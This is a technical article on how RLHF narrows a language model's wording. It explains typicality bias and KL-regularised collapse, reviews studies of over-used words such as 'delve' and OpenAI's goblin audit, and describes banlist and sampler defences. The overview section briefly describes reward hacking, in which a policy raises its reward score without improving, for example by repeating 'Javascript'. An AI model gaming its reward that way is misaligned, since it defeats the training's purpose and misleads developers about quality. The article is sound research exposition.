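# Word penalties and diverse reference answers as defences against stylistic collapse in RLHF

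## What stylistic collapse is and how RLHF produces it

Stylistic collapse is the narrowing of a language model's outputs to a few words, phrasings and structures when many others would serve as well. A collapsed model might, for example, open every poem with the same three words. The narrowing shows most clearly after developers train a model on human preferences, a late step in turning a general text predictor into a chatbot. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on this kind of training, Lambert lists "Certainly!", "As an AI language model…" and a great deal of hedging as some signatures of early chat models. Researchers mostly use the broader term "mode collapse", which also covers lost variety in content, such as naming the same US state whenever a user asks for one. The same training can reduce variety in both style and content, and many of the experiments do not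 separate the two.

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a model that has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate examples of good answers. This starting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the better one in each pair.

A second model, the reward model, turns those choices into numbers. It learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, such that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

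$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The share of raters who prefer the first answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 55% when the first answer scores 0.2 higher, and about 73% when it scores 1 higher.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It produces sample answers (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Pushed far enough, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. A policy can raise its score without getting better, or while getting worse, which is reward hacking; one specimen in Lambert's lecture is an output that repeats "Javascript" over and over.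 So developers charge the policy for straying from the starting model $\pi_0$. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the policy writes the answer divided by the probability that the starting model does. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, and Lambert describes the penalty as the main tool against over-optimisation in practice.

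Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular way to run the reinforcement learning step. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, so the first answer gets an advantage of +0.2 and becomes more likely, the last gets −0.2 and becomes less likely, and the middle two get zero. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy.

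Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on each pair then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model.

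### Two kinds of narrowing

Suppose a user gives two models the same ten short-story prompts, ten times each. The first model writes one story per prompt and repeats it every time, but its lighthouse story and its bakery story have no phrase in common. The second model picks at random from ten stock openings, whatever the prompt. Its ten lighthouse stories differ from one another, and so do its ten bakery stories, but the same openings appear in both sets.

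The first model has low within-prompt diversity, meaning that its answers to the same prompt barely differ. The second has high cross-prompt repetition, meaning that it uses the same expressions in answers to different prompts. Sampling one prompt many times will miss the second problem, and taking one answer from each of many prompts will miss the first.

Real models show both faults. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for a uniform random choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The largest collection of text showing cross-prompt repetition comes from Matthews and Hamilton's *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), in which 16 open-weight models wrote over 1.1 million poems across 15 forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.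 OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and models in the Ministral family opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

The models still used rarer words. Even the model with the fewest rhymes used nearly 3,800 different rhyming words, though it seldom used most of them. Across the models, the most frequent 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of word occurrences, counting each word once per poem. In a set of published human poems, the figure was about 25%, though that set had only 1,442 poems and did not match the models' mix of forms and topics. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished, instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show which stage of training narrowed the models' word choice.

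### How a slight preference becomes a near-monopoly

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The ratio of any two answers' probabilities is therefore the starting model's ratio times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

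If the starting model uses two phrasings equally often and 55% of raters prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.2. When $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy uses the phrasings in the ratio 55 to 45, matching the raters' preferences. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio is $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1, and at 0.01 it is roughly 500 million to 1. The second phrasing almost disappears, although nearly half the raters preferred it, because these ratios are optimal under the training objective and not the result of a fault in the optimiser.

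GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that solving the objective correctly causes the loss of diversity, so a better optimiser would not prevent it. They find that forward KL, which measures the divergence in the other direction, does not reliably prevent it either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead concludes from the same formula that the KL term prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but one phrasing can still appear 500 million times as often as another, which for a reader is effectively the same as collapse.

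The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep whatever probability ratio the starting model gave them, because the exponential factors cancel. If supervised fine-tuning left one opening a hundred times as common as another, and both earn the same reward, reinforcement learning leaves it a hundred times as common at any value of $\beta$. As *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out, lowering the penalty therefore does not make a good answer that started out rare more common relative to equally rewarded answers.

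### Raters prefer familiar text

So a small, steady bias in the ratings could do a lot of damage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that there is one, which they call typicality bias: annotators favour familiar text. They draw on older findings in psychology, such as that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. In their model the reward is the answer's real merit plus a bonus for being typical,

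$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y|x)$$

(they add a noise term that depends only on the prompt). The logarithm of the model's own probability stands for typicality, since a model that has read most of the web gives high probability to ordinary text. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

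Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so the policy exaggerates the starting model's existing tendencies. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the starting model produces the first twice as often. With $\alpha$ equal to $2\beta$, $\gamma$ is 3 and the ratio rises from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. The effect is strongest where many answers are equally good, as with jokes and stories, because typicality then determines which answers are most likely.

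To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then computed how probable each response was under two large pretrained models. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

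That is good evidence that raters lean towards predictable text, but it is harder to say whether the lean is a bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear prose may also be more predictable, so some of the measured $\alpha$ may reflect real merit. The estimates also depend on per-token probabilities and the units of the helpfulness ratings, so dividing them by a training run's $\beta$ does not give its $\gamma$. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' lean towards conventional responses.

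### Frequent answers reinforce themselves

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate a cause in the learning rule itself, one that would operate even if raters had no bias at all. A policy learns only from the answers that it samples, and it samples common answers more often, so common answers get more updates. For a simplified policy that picks among a fixed set of outcomes and maximises average reward, they derive

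$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, the reward minus the policy's current average.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are equally good and get a reward of 1, while C is bad and gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A therefore moves further ahead of B and gets a still larger share of the next round of updates.

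Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards. Their equation supports a slightly weaker claim, that the drift occurs only when some answers earn lower rewards than others. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In the example, as C becomes rarer, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages of A and B shrink, and the drift slows down. Real training does produce bad answers, at least early on, so the drift can occur there.

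A KL penalty changes the argument more than the paper suggests. It makes each answer's effective reward $r - \beta \log(p/\pi_0)$. Once A has gained on B relative to the starting model, A's effective reward is lower than B's, which pushes their ratio back toward its starting value. At the optimum, the ratio is the same as in the starting model, here 5 to 3. The runaway therefore happens only if there is no penalty, or if the penalty is too weak to restore the balance before training stops. Sinha and colleagues say the KL term merely opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. That is fair for small $\beta$, but it does not show that collapse will happen.

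Their experiments show this drift in a grid world with two equally rewarded endings, where 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training, then settled on the ending with 35 paths almost 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, which cancels the advantage of being common. On puzzles with a known list of valid causal graphs, a small Gemma model trained this way recovered 44% of the valid answers, against 16% with ordinary GRPO. Both runs had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not ensure broad coverage, though the 16% could also result from a starting model that already favoured a few graphs.

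The remedy requires counting identical outcomes, which is easy with graphs. Two essays almost never match word for word, so anyone applying it to prose must first decide what counts as the same style.

### What the experiments on RLHF found

Later work mostly starts from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared models at successive stages of the pipeline, all built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In the main diversity test, each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. The researchers measured variety by the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another.

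On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a single post were far less varied than the supervised model's. On the third, there was no meaningful difference. RLHF also lowered diversity across different posts, but much less. Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On the first two measures, these summaries varied across posts at least as much as the supervised model's. The reward model's preferences alone therefore cannot explain the loss of diversity across posts, and the reinforcement learning is the more likely cause.

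They also raised the KL weight $\beta$, which according to the exact solution should bring the policy closer to the supervised model and restore some of its variety. Performance dropped, as expected, but so did within-prompt diversity. This does not refute the solution, which describes the optimum, because a finite training run may stop well short of it. The result does suggest that adjusting $\beta$ is a poor way to control variety.

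The evidence is limited because Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in their initial diversity tests on instruction-following models, which are much closer to chatbots. They suspected that their measures suit short texts and that the longer RLHF answers confused the comparison.

Later work has confirmed the general picture but disagrees about which training stage causes the collapse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, drew answers with a single meaning, though that may not be a fault for a factual question. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work in which some model families lost most of their variety during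 supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also finds that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human texts they should match. A defence that acts only on the reinforcement learning step may therefore come too late for some models and be largely unnecessary for others.

One defence penalises the model for outputs that contain or resemble expressions from a list of over-used ones. The other trains the model on a varied set of chosen answers or scores its outputs against them.

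## Finding the words and phrases a model over-uses

A penalty on over-used expressions needs a banlist, and nobody can write a good one from memory. Readers soon noticed how often ChatGPT wrote "delve", but counting word frequencies also reveals over-use of ordinary words such as "additionally".

To list the words a model over-uses, developers sample its answers to many different prompts, since answers to a single prompt would mostly show the vocabulary of that subject. They then divide each word's frequency in the answers by its frequency in a baseline, usually human writing or text from the same model at an earlier stage of training. The words with the highest ratios become candidates, and a person reviews them and removes any that rank high by accident. The same method works for phrases and sentence patterns, once someone has defined what counts as an instance.

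Juzek and Ward (2024) made an early systematic search for over-used words in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They looked for words that became more common between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, an archive of biomedical abstracts. About 7,300 words passed a significance test, so they read down the ranking, discarding words with an obvious explanation (such as "omicron"), until they had 50 that they could not explain. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts on the same subjects as human scientists, it used 21 of those 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", significantly more than the scientists did.

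The baseline determines what the ratio means. Comparing the model with human text shows which words it uses more than people do, if the text predates chatbots and covers the same subjects. Comparing it with text from the pretrained model shows which words later training made more common, but a word can become more common and still be rarer than in human writing. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of one Mandarin construction, shows how this could happen. Of the twelve open checkpoints tested (saved copies of models at different training stages), ten used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text. A checkpoint at 0.4 could double its use and still fall short of the human rate. The commercial models in the study ranged from 2.38 to 8.68, so they plainly over-used the construction.

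### Llama before and after instruction and preference training

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares the Base version of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, which was trained only to predict text, with the Instruct version, which also went through instruction tuning and DPO on preference data.

They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and dropped the very short ones, which left 9,853. Each model received the first half of every abstract and continued it. GPT-4o then removed chatbot remarks such as "Certainly, here is ...", leaving about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software reduced each word to its dictionary form and marked its part of speech, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together while "run" the noun and "run" the verb counted apart. These are some of the words with the largest increases:

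| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |

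Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves of the abstracts. So for this model and genre, comparing against Base produced almost no false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many over-used words the comparison missed, which would include any that Base already over-used. Juzek and Ward did collect 32 words that earlier papers had named as typical of language models, and 28 of them were on the Llama list.

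### When the baseline is close to zero

The percentages in the table are much less reliable than they look. Fourteen of the nineteen words that Juzek and Ward tabulate have a Base rate of 0.6 per million, which in a corpus of 2.3 million words means one or two occurrences. If "nuanced" appeared once in Base's output, a second occurrence would have cut the increase from about 8,300% to about 4,100%, and with no occurrences the formula would have divided by zero.

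Subject matter can also produce large ratios. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct's continuations stayed on that subject while Base's did not. "Theanine", a compound in tea, is probably on the list for a similar reason.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, uses a more robust version of the ratio. He cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, up to 100,000 per language, had GPT-4.1-mini continue each first half, and compared its continuations with the original second halves. He made four changes to the counting used in a simple frequency ratio.

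The model must use a word at least 20 times before the word gets a score, which removes flukes such as a word that appears twice in the model's text and never in the baseline. Each continuation counts once at most, however often it repeats the word. This is document frequency, the number of texts that contain a word, and it stops one text about radar from counting ten times. Juzek looks only at the first 12 tokens (words, roughly) of each continuation, so a model gains nothing by writing at greater length. Finally, he adds one half to every count, which is Jeffreys smoothing:

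$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{c_M(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{c_H(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

Here $c_M$ is the number of model continuations that contain the word and $c_H$ is the number of human ones. The full formula also divides each count by the number of continuations plus one, but these divisors cancel when the two sets are the same size. "Additionally" appeared in 421 model continuations and no human ones, so its smoothed ratio is 421.5 divided by 0.5, or 843. Without smoothing, it would be infinite.

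Smoothing keeps the ratio finite, but a handful of human uses can still decide the ranking. "Captivated" appeared in 94 model continuations and one human one, while "conservationist" appeared in 31 model continuations and no human ones. Both get a ratio of 63, so one use by one journalist cancels out a threefold difference in how often the model wrote the word. The plain difference in frequency, which Juzek also calculates, is therefore a useful second measure. "Emphasize" has a ratio of 314, which ranks it below "additionally", but it appeared in 5,180 model continuations and 16 human ones. A reader of the model's text would meet it about twelve times as often as "additionally".

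Someone still has to read the list. Document frequency limits the effect of one long text about radar, but five short texts about radar still count as five. The ranking is stable, though. When Juzek repeated the English analysis with different random seeds, the new rankings correlated at about 0.96 with the original. A run on only 20,000 sentences did as well, so a developer doesn't need an enormous sample to get a usable ranking.

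### Whether the raters wanted these words

If human raters prefer answers that contain words like "underscore", preference training will keep teaching the model to use them, and changing the ratings might work better than penalising the words. The 2024 study tried to test whether raters have this preference, but failed. Its participants, recruited in India, slightly preferred the abstracts without the 21 words, but the difference was not significant. They seemed to dislike abstracts that opened with "delve".

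For the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward changed how they made the texts. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. The researchers kept only those that were between 90 and 110 words long and contained none of the 21 notorious words. They scored each text by adding up the Base-to-Instruct increases of its words. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest, and they used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. Both texts in a pair therefore came from the same model and covered the same material, but one was much richer in words that Instruct over-used.

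They recruited 400 people, nine-tenths from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the better text. Almost half the participants dropped out of the analysis, most for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

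A chi-square test on these totals gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They come from only 30 pairs, and some pairs could be lopsided for reasons unrelated to the word list. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences among pairs and among participants. They report its estimate, 0.524, as highly significant, but they tested it against zero, and people choosing at random would produce 0.5. The published z-value of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 56%. By this calculation, the results lean towards a preference for the listed words but do not rule out that there is none.

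Even a small preference can matter, since preference training can magnify it. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a 52.4 to 47.6 split between two equally common phrasings would in theory make the preferred one nearly 7 times as common as the other.

"Nuanced" is harder to explain. Participants chose the high-scoring text only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, against 54.5% in the other pairs. So these raters seem to have disliked the word with the largest increase in the whole study, and training on their choices should have made it rarer. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" had in the earlier study. Llama's own raters, who worked before the experiment, may not have reacted that way. This is plausible, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and say it needs a new test.

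Besides DPO, Instruct went through instruction tuning, tool-use training, and safety training, which Base did not. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown any of these to cause over-use of words, which leaves preference training as the most plausible source.

Later evidence suggests that differences between a pretrained model and its finished version can come mostly from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The study ran the same prompts on OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The pretrained checkpoint never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The rate was 14% after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after the final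 round of reinforcement learning. Across all 96 prompts, the share of OLMo's answers that matched the most common answer of the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added only four points.

One-word answers are very different from scientific prose, and pretrained models often fail to answer a question at all, so part of that jump comes from the model learning the format. The right comparison for Juzek and Ward's question would be between ordinary text written by checkpoints from just before and just after preference training. They now recommend OLMo as an option.

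The evidence that RLHF causes over-use is even weaker for whole constructions than for single words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase in order to strengthen it. The paper attributes the figure's over-use to RLHF, but states that this is an inference from findings about single words, made without comparing models before and after training. The Llama study gives good evidence about which words the finished model over-uses, but weak evidence about why. That is enough to build a banlist, but removing the cause also requires knowing why the model over-uses those words.

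### The goblin audit

OpenAI could examine the reward itself, which Juzek and Ward could not. Its post-mortem *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins. After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Compared with ChatGPT before the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common.

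The numbers did not look alarming, and little happened until GPT-5.4, when the creatures appeared much more often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects some of the lines users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came mostly from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, it used the word almost 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

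OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task is what makes this audit useful. If researchers pooled all tasks together, a batch of fantasy stories could earn high scores and contain many goblins without either causing the other. A policy trained with GRPO learns from the same kind of comparison. (OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used.)

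The 76.2% is a share of datasets, though, and the post-mortem doesn't give the size of the score difference. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in finished answers and scoring them again would test this. The effect on training would be much the same either way, since the whole answer becomes more likely, goblins included. The case is also weak evidence about human taste. Mother Jones describes the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions only a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether people or a model produced it.

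The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. The company also describes a loop in which some rewarded answers containing goblins became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them before any new reward was applied. When researchers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. They did not count "frog" as a tic because most of its uses were legitimate.

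### Removing the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. These measures act on the source of the habit, so they don't require a penalty on the model's outputs.

It makes sense to change both the reward and the data. If fine-tuning data has already made goblin metaphors common, removing their extra reward stops the increase but doesn't make them rarer, because equally rewarded phrasings keep their starting ratio. Filtering the data lowers their starting frequency, but if the reward still favours them, training could make them common again.

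GPT-5.5 didn't get the fix because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex's prompt that told the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppressed these mentions in Codex without changing the model itself, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to turn it off.

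OpenAI appears to have published no follow-up on the goblins by early October 2026, so it isn't publicly known whether the new reward and the filtered data kept goblins out of later models.

Removing the cause, where possible, seems preferable to a penalty because the model then has no incentive to switch to a near-synonym. But the goblins were an unusually easy case because the word was rare and one reward stood out. Nobody can delete a slight preference for "underscore" that is spread over thousands of raters' choices. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting a more varied group of raters, or rebalancing the preference data after collecting it. Both ideas are reasonable, but their experiment tests neither. A developer who starts from someone else's finished model usually has no access to the reward or the data, and so can only suppress the words.

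### Deciding what goes on the list

Statistical significance is a poor guide to how long a banlist should be, because even slight differences are significant in a corpus of millions of words. Penalising all 814 of Llama's over-used words would interfere with much normal academic vocabulary. Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the signal is in the top-ranked words. Juzek measured how much more common GPT's over-used words became in news writing between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, on the theory that the models influenced journalists. The top 20 words in each language rose by an average of 15.1%, and the top 50 by 9.9%.

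If the list is very short, a model may replace the listed words with the next most common ones. In Parikh's survey, models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second one. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. These models were not under any penalty, but the pattern suggests that banning only the most common word could lead a model to over-use the next one, so it is worth checking the next words in the ranking before choosing a cut-off.

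Building a list from the model in training, on the kinds of prompts its users send, is safer than borrowing one. Borrowing saves effort, and lists do overlap, as the 28 familiar words on Llama's list show, but the overlap varies a great deal. In Juzek's English data, the rankings of GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku correlated at 0.85, while those of GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini correlated at only 0.46. Lists also differ by genre. One from PubMed abstracts would not contain "Elara", a name that a system called Antislop flags as over-used in model-written fiction. Developers also need to renew their list, since a new release can over-use different words or phrases, as GPT-5.1 did.

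A frequency ratio can show that a model uses a word too often, but not which uses are legitimate. Journalists wrote "emphasize" in 16 of the 100,000 continuations, so a model should match that rate rather than avoid the word entirely. OpenAI's prompt instruction made an exception for relevant creatures, and *Not X, but When* judges its Mandarin construction by whether it suits the context. Such judgements take more work than counting, because a person or another model has to read the sentence.

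The hardest mistakes to spot are words that are over-used only by the standards of one group of writers. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English, where the word might be more common. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no evidence that their 21 words were especially frequent in any of them, but most sections of the corpus contain only about a million words. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words. If it is about that rare in general English, a section would contain it once or not at all, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

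Juzek warns that using such word lists to detect AI text could stigmatise non-standard varieties of English, especially those of non-native speakers. A banlist carries a related risk. If the baseline is American news, a phrase that is ordinary in Lagos or Delhi can look like one the model over-uses, and the penalty will train the model to avoid it. Before using a list, developers can compare it with text by the model's intended users and remove the words they use themselves.

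## Suppressing listed words during generation and through preference pairs

After RLHF, a developer can block the expressions on a banlist as the model generates text, or train the model a little further so that it stops producing them.

### Banning tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest way to ban a listed word is to subtract a large number, such as 100, from the logit of its first token, so that the model almost never picks that token.

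Banning a word by its first token also blocks other words that start with that token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If the software splits it into "cat" and "atonic", the ban blocks every word that begins with the token "cat". Thoughtworks' *Anti-slopping*, a summary from the employer of one of the researchers, gives the example of "indigestible", where the ban could also block "in". Longer lists block more words this way. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 expressions with this method, the writing-quality score of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 68 out of 100 to 28. Its stories became repetitive and incoherent, with errors in spelling and grammar.

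A ban can instead apply only to the token that would complete the listed word, which leaves the model free to use other words that begin with "cat". But by then the model has already written "cat" and has to make some other word out of it. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in an English-to-Czech system, making it paraphrase its own translations by penalising the words it had used the first time. With mild penalties, waiting for the whole word preserved quality slightly better. With penalties heavy enough to remove about 70% of the forbidden words, it scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 32.5 for penalising every piece of a word and 46.5 for the unpenalised system. The leftover word beginnings may be one reason for the lower score, though the paper didn't test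 this, and whole-word penalties did better in its other task, correcting mistranslated words.

### How words slip past a ban

Jon and colleagues also trained a translation model to read a list of forbidden words alongside each sentence and avoid them. Only 9% of the forbidden words appeared in its translations in their exact form, but 34% appeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form. The model had often kept the word and changed its ending, and in one case it replaced "diskusi" with the alternative spelling "diskuzi". Another forbidden word appeared because a quotation mark in front of it changed how the software split it into tokens.

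The researchers tried training on word stems instead, so that the model would learn to avoid all forms of a word. The gap between the share of forbidden words that appeared in any form and the share that appeared in their exact form narrowed from 25 points to 17, which they count as a partial success. However, both shares rose, to 39% and 22% respectively.

This problem should be smaller in English, because English words have far fewer endings than Czech ones, but it still occurs. Paech and colleagues profiled 67 models and found that the words on the most lists were "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering". Their software matches only whole words, so that a ban on "cat" doesn't block "cation". Each form of "flicker" therefore needs its own entry.

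### The Antislop sampler

Antislop (Paech et al., ICLR 2026) first has a model write 2,000 stories from Reddit writing prompts, then ranks the words and the two- and three-word sequences that the model overuses. Gemma-3-12B used "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as people do (the software skips small words such as "against"). In the published settings, a banlist of 2,000 entries contains 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

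The sampler is a program that controls how the model picks its tokens. It checks the text for listed expressions as the model writes. When a full expression appears, the sampler deletes the text back to the expression's first token and multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a ban strength between 0 and 1. It then draws a new token, and the model continues from there. Because the sampler acts only on whole expressions, a ban on "voice barely above a whisper" does not affect other uses of "voice". The sampler can also match patterns with variable wording. A set of rules for "not X, but Y" removed every match from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small model that over-used the construction.

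A strict ban would block the word "tapestry" even when the user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving. Paech and colleagues therefore use what they call a soft ban, which combines a moderate ban strength with min-p filtering. Min-p filtering discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's.

Suppose the essay begins "The art of", and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. "Tapestry" is on the banlist, so the sampler backtracks and, with a ban strength of 0.2, multiplies its probability by $10^{-2}$, leaving 0.0099. "Mural" is now about 5% as likely as "Tapestry". A min-p threshold of 0.1 excludes tokens less than 10% as likely as the top one, so the sampler discards "Mural" and picks "Tapestry" again. It then ignores the match at that position to avoid an endless loop. In a sentence with several good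 alternatives, the sampler would usually pick one of them after the same reduction.

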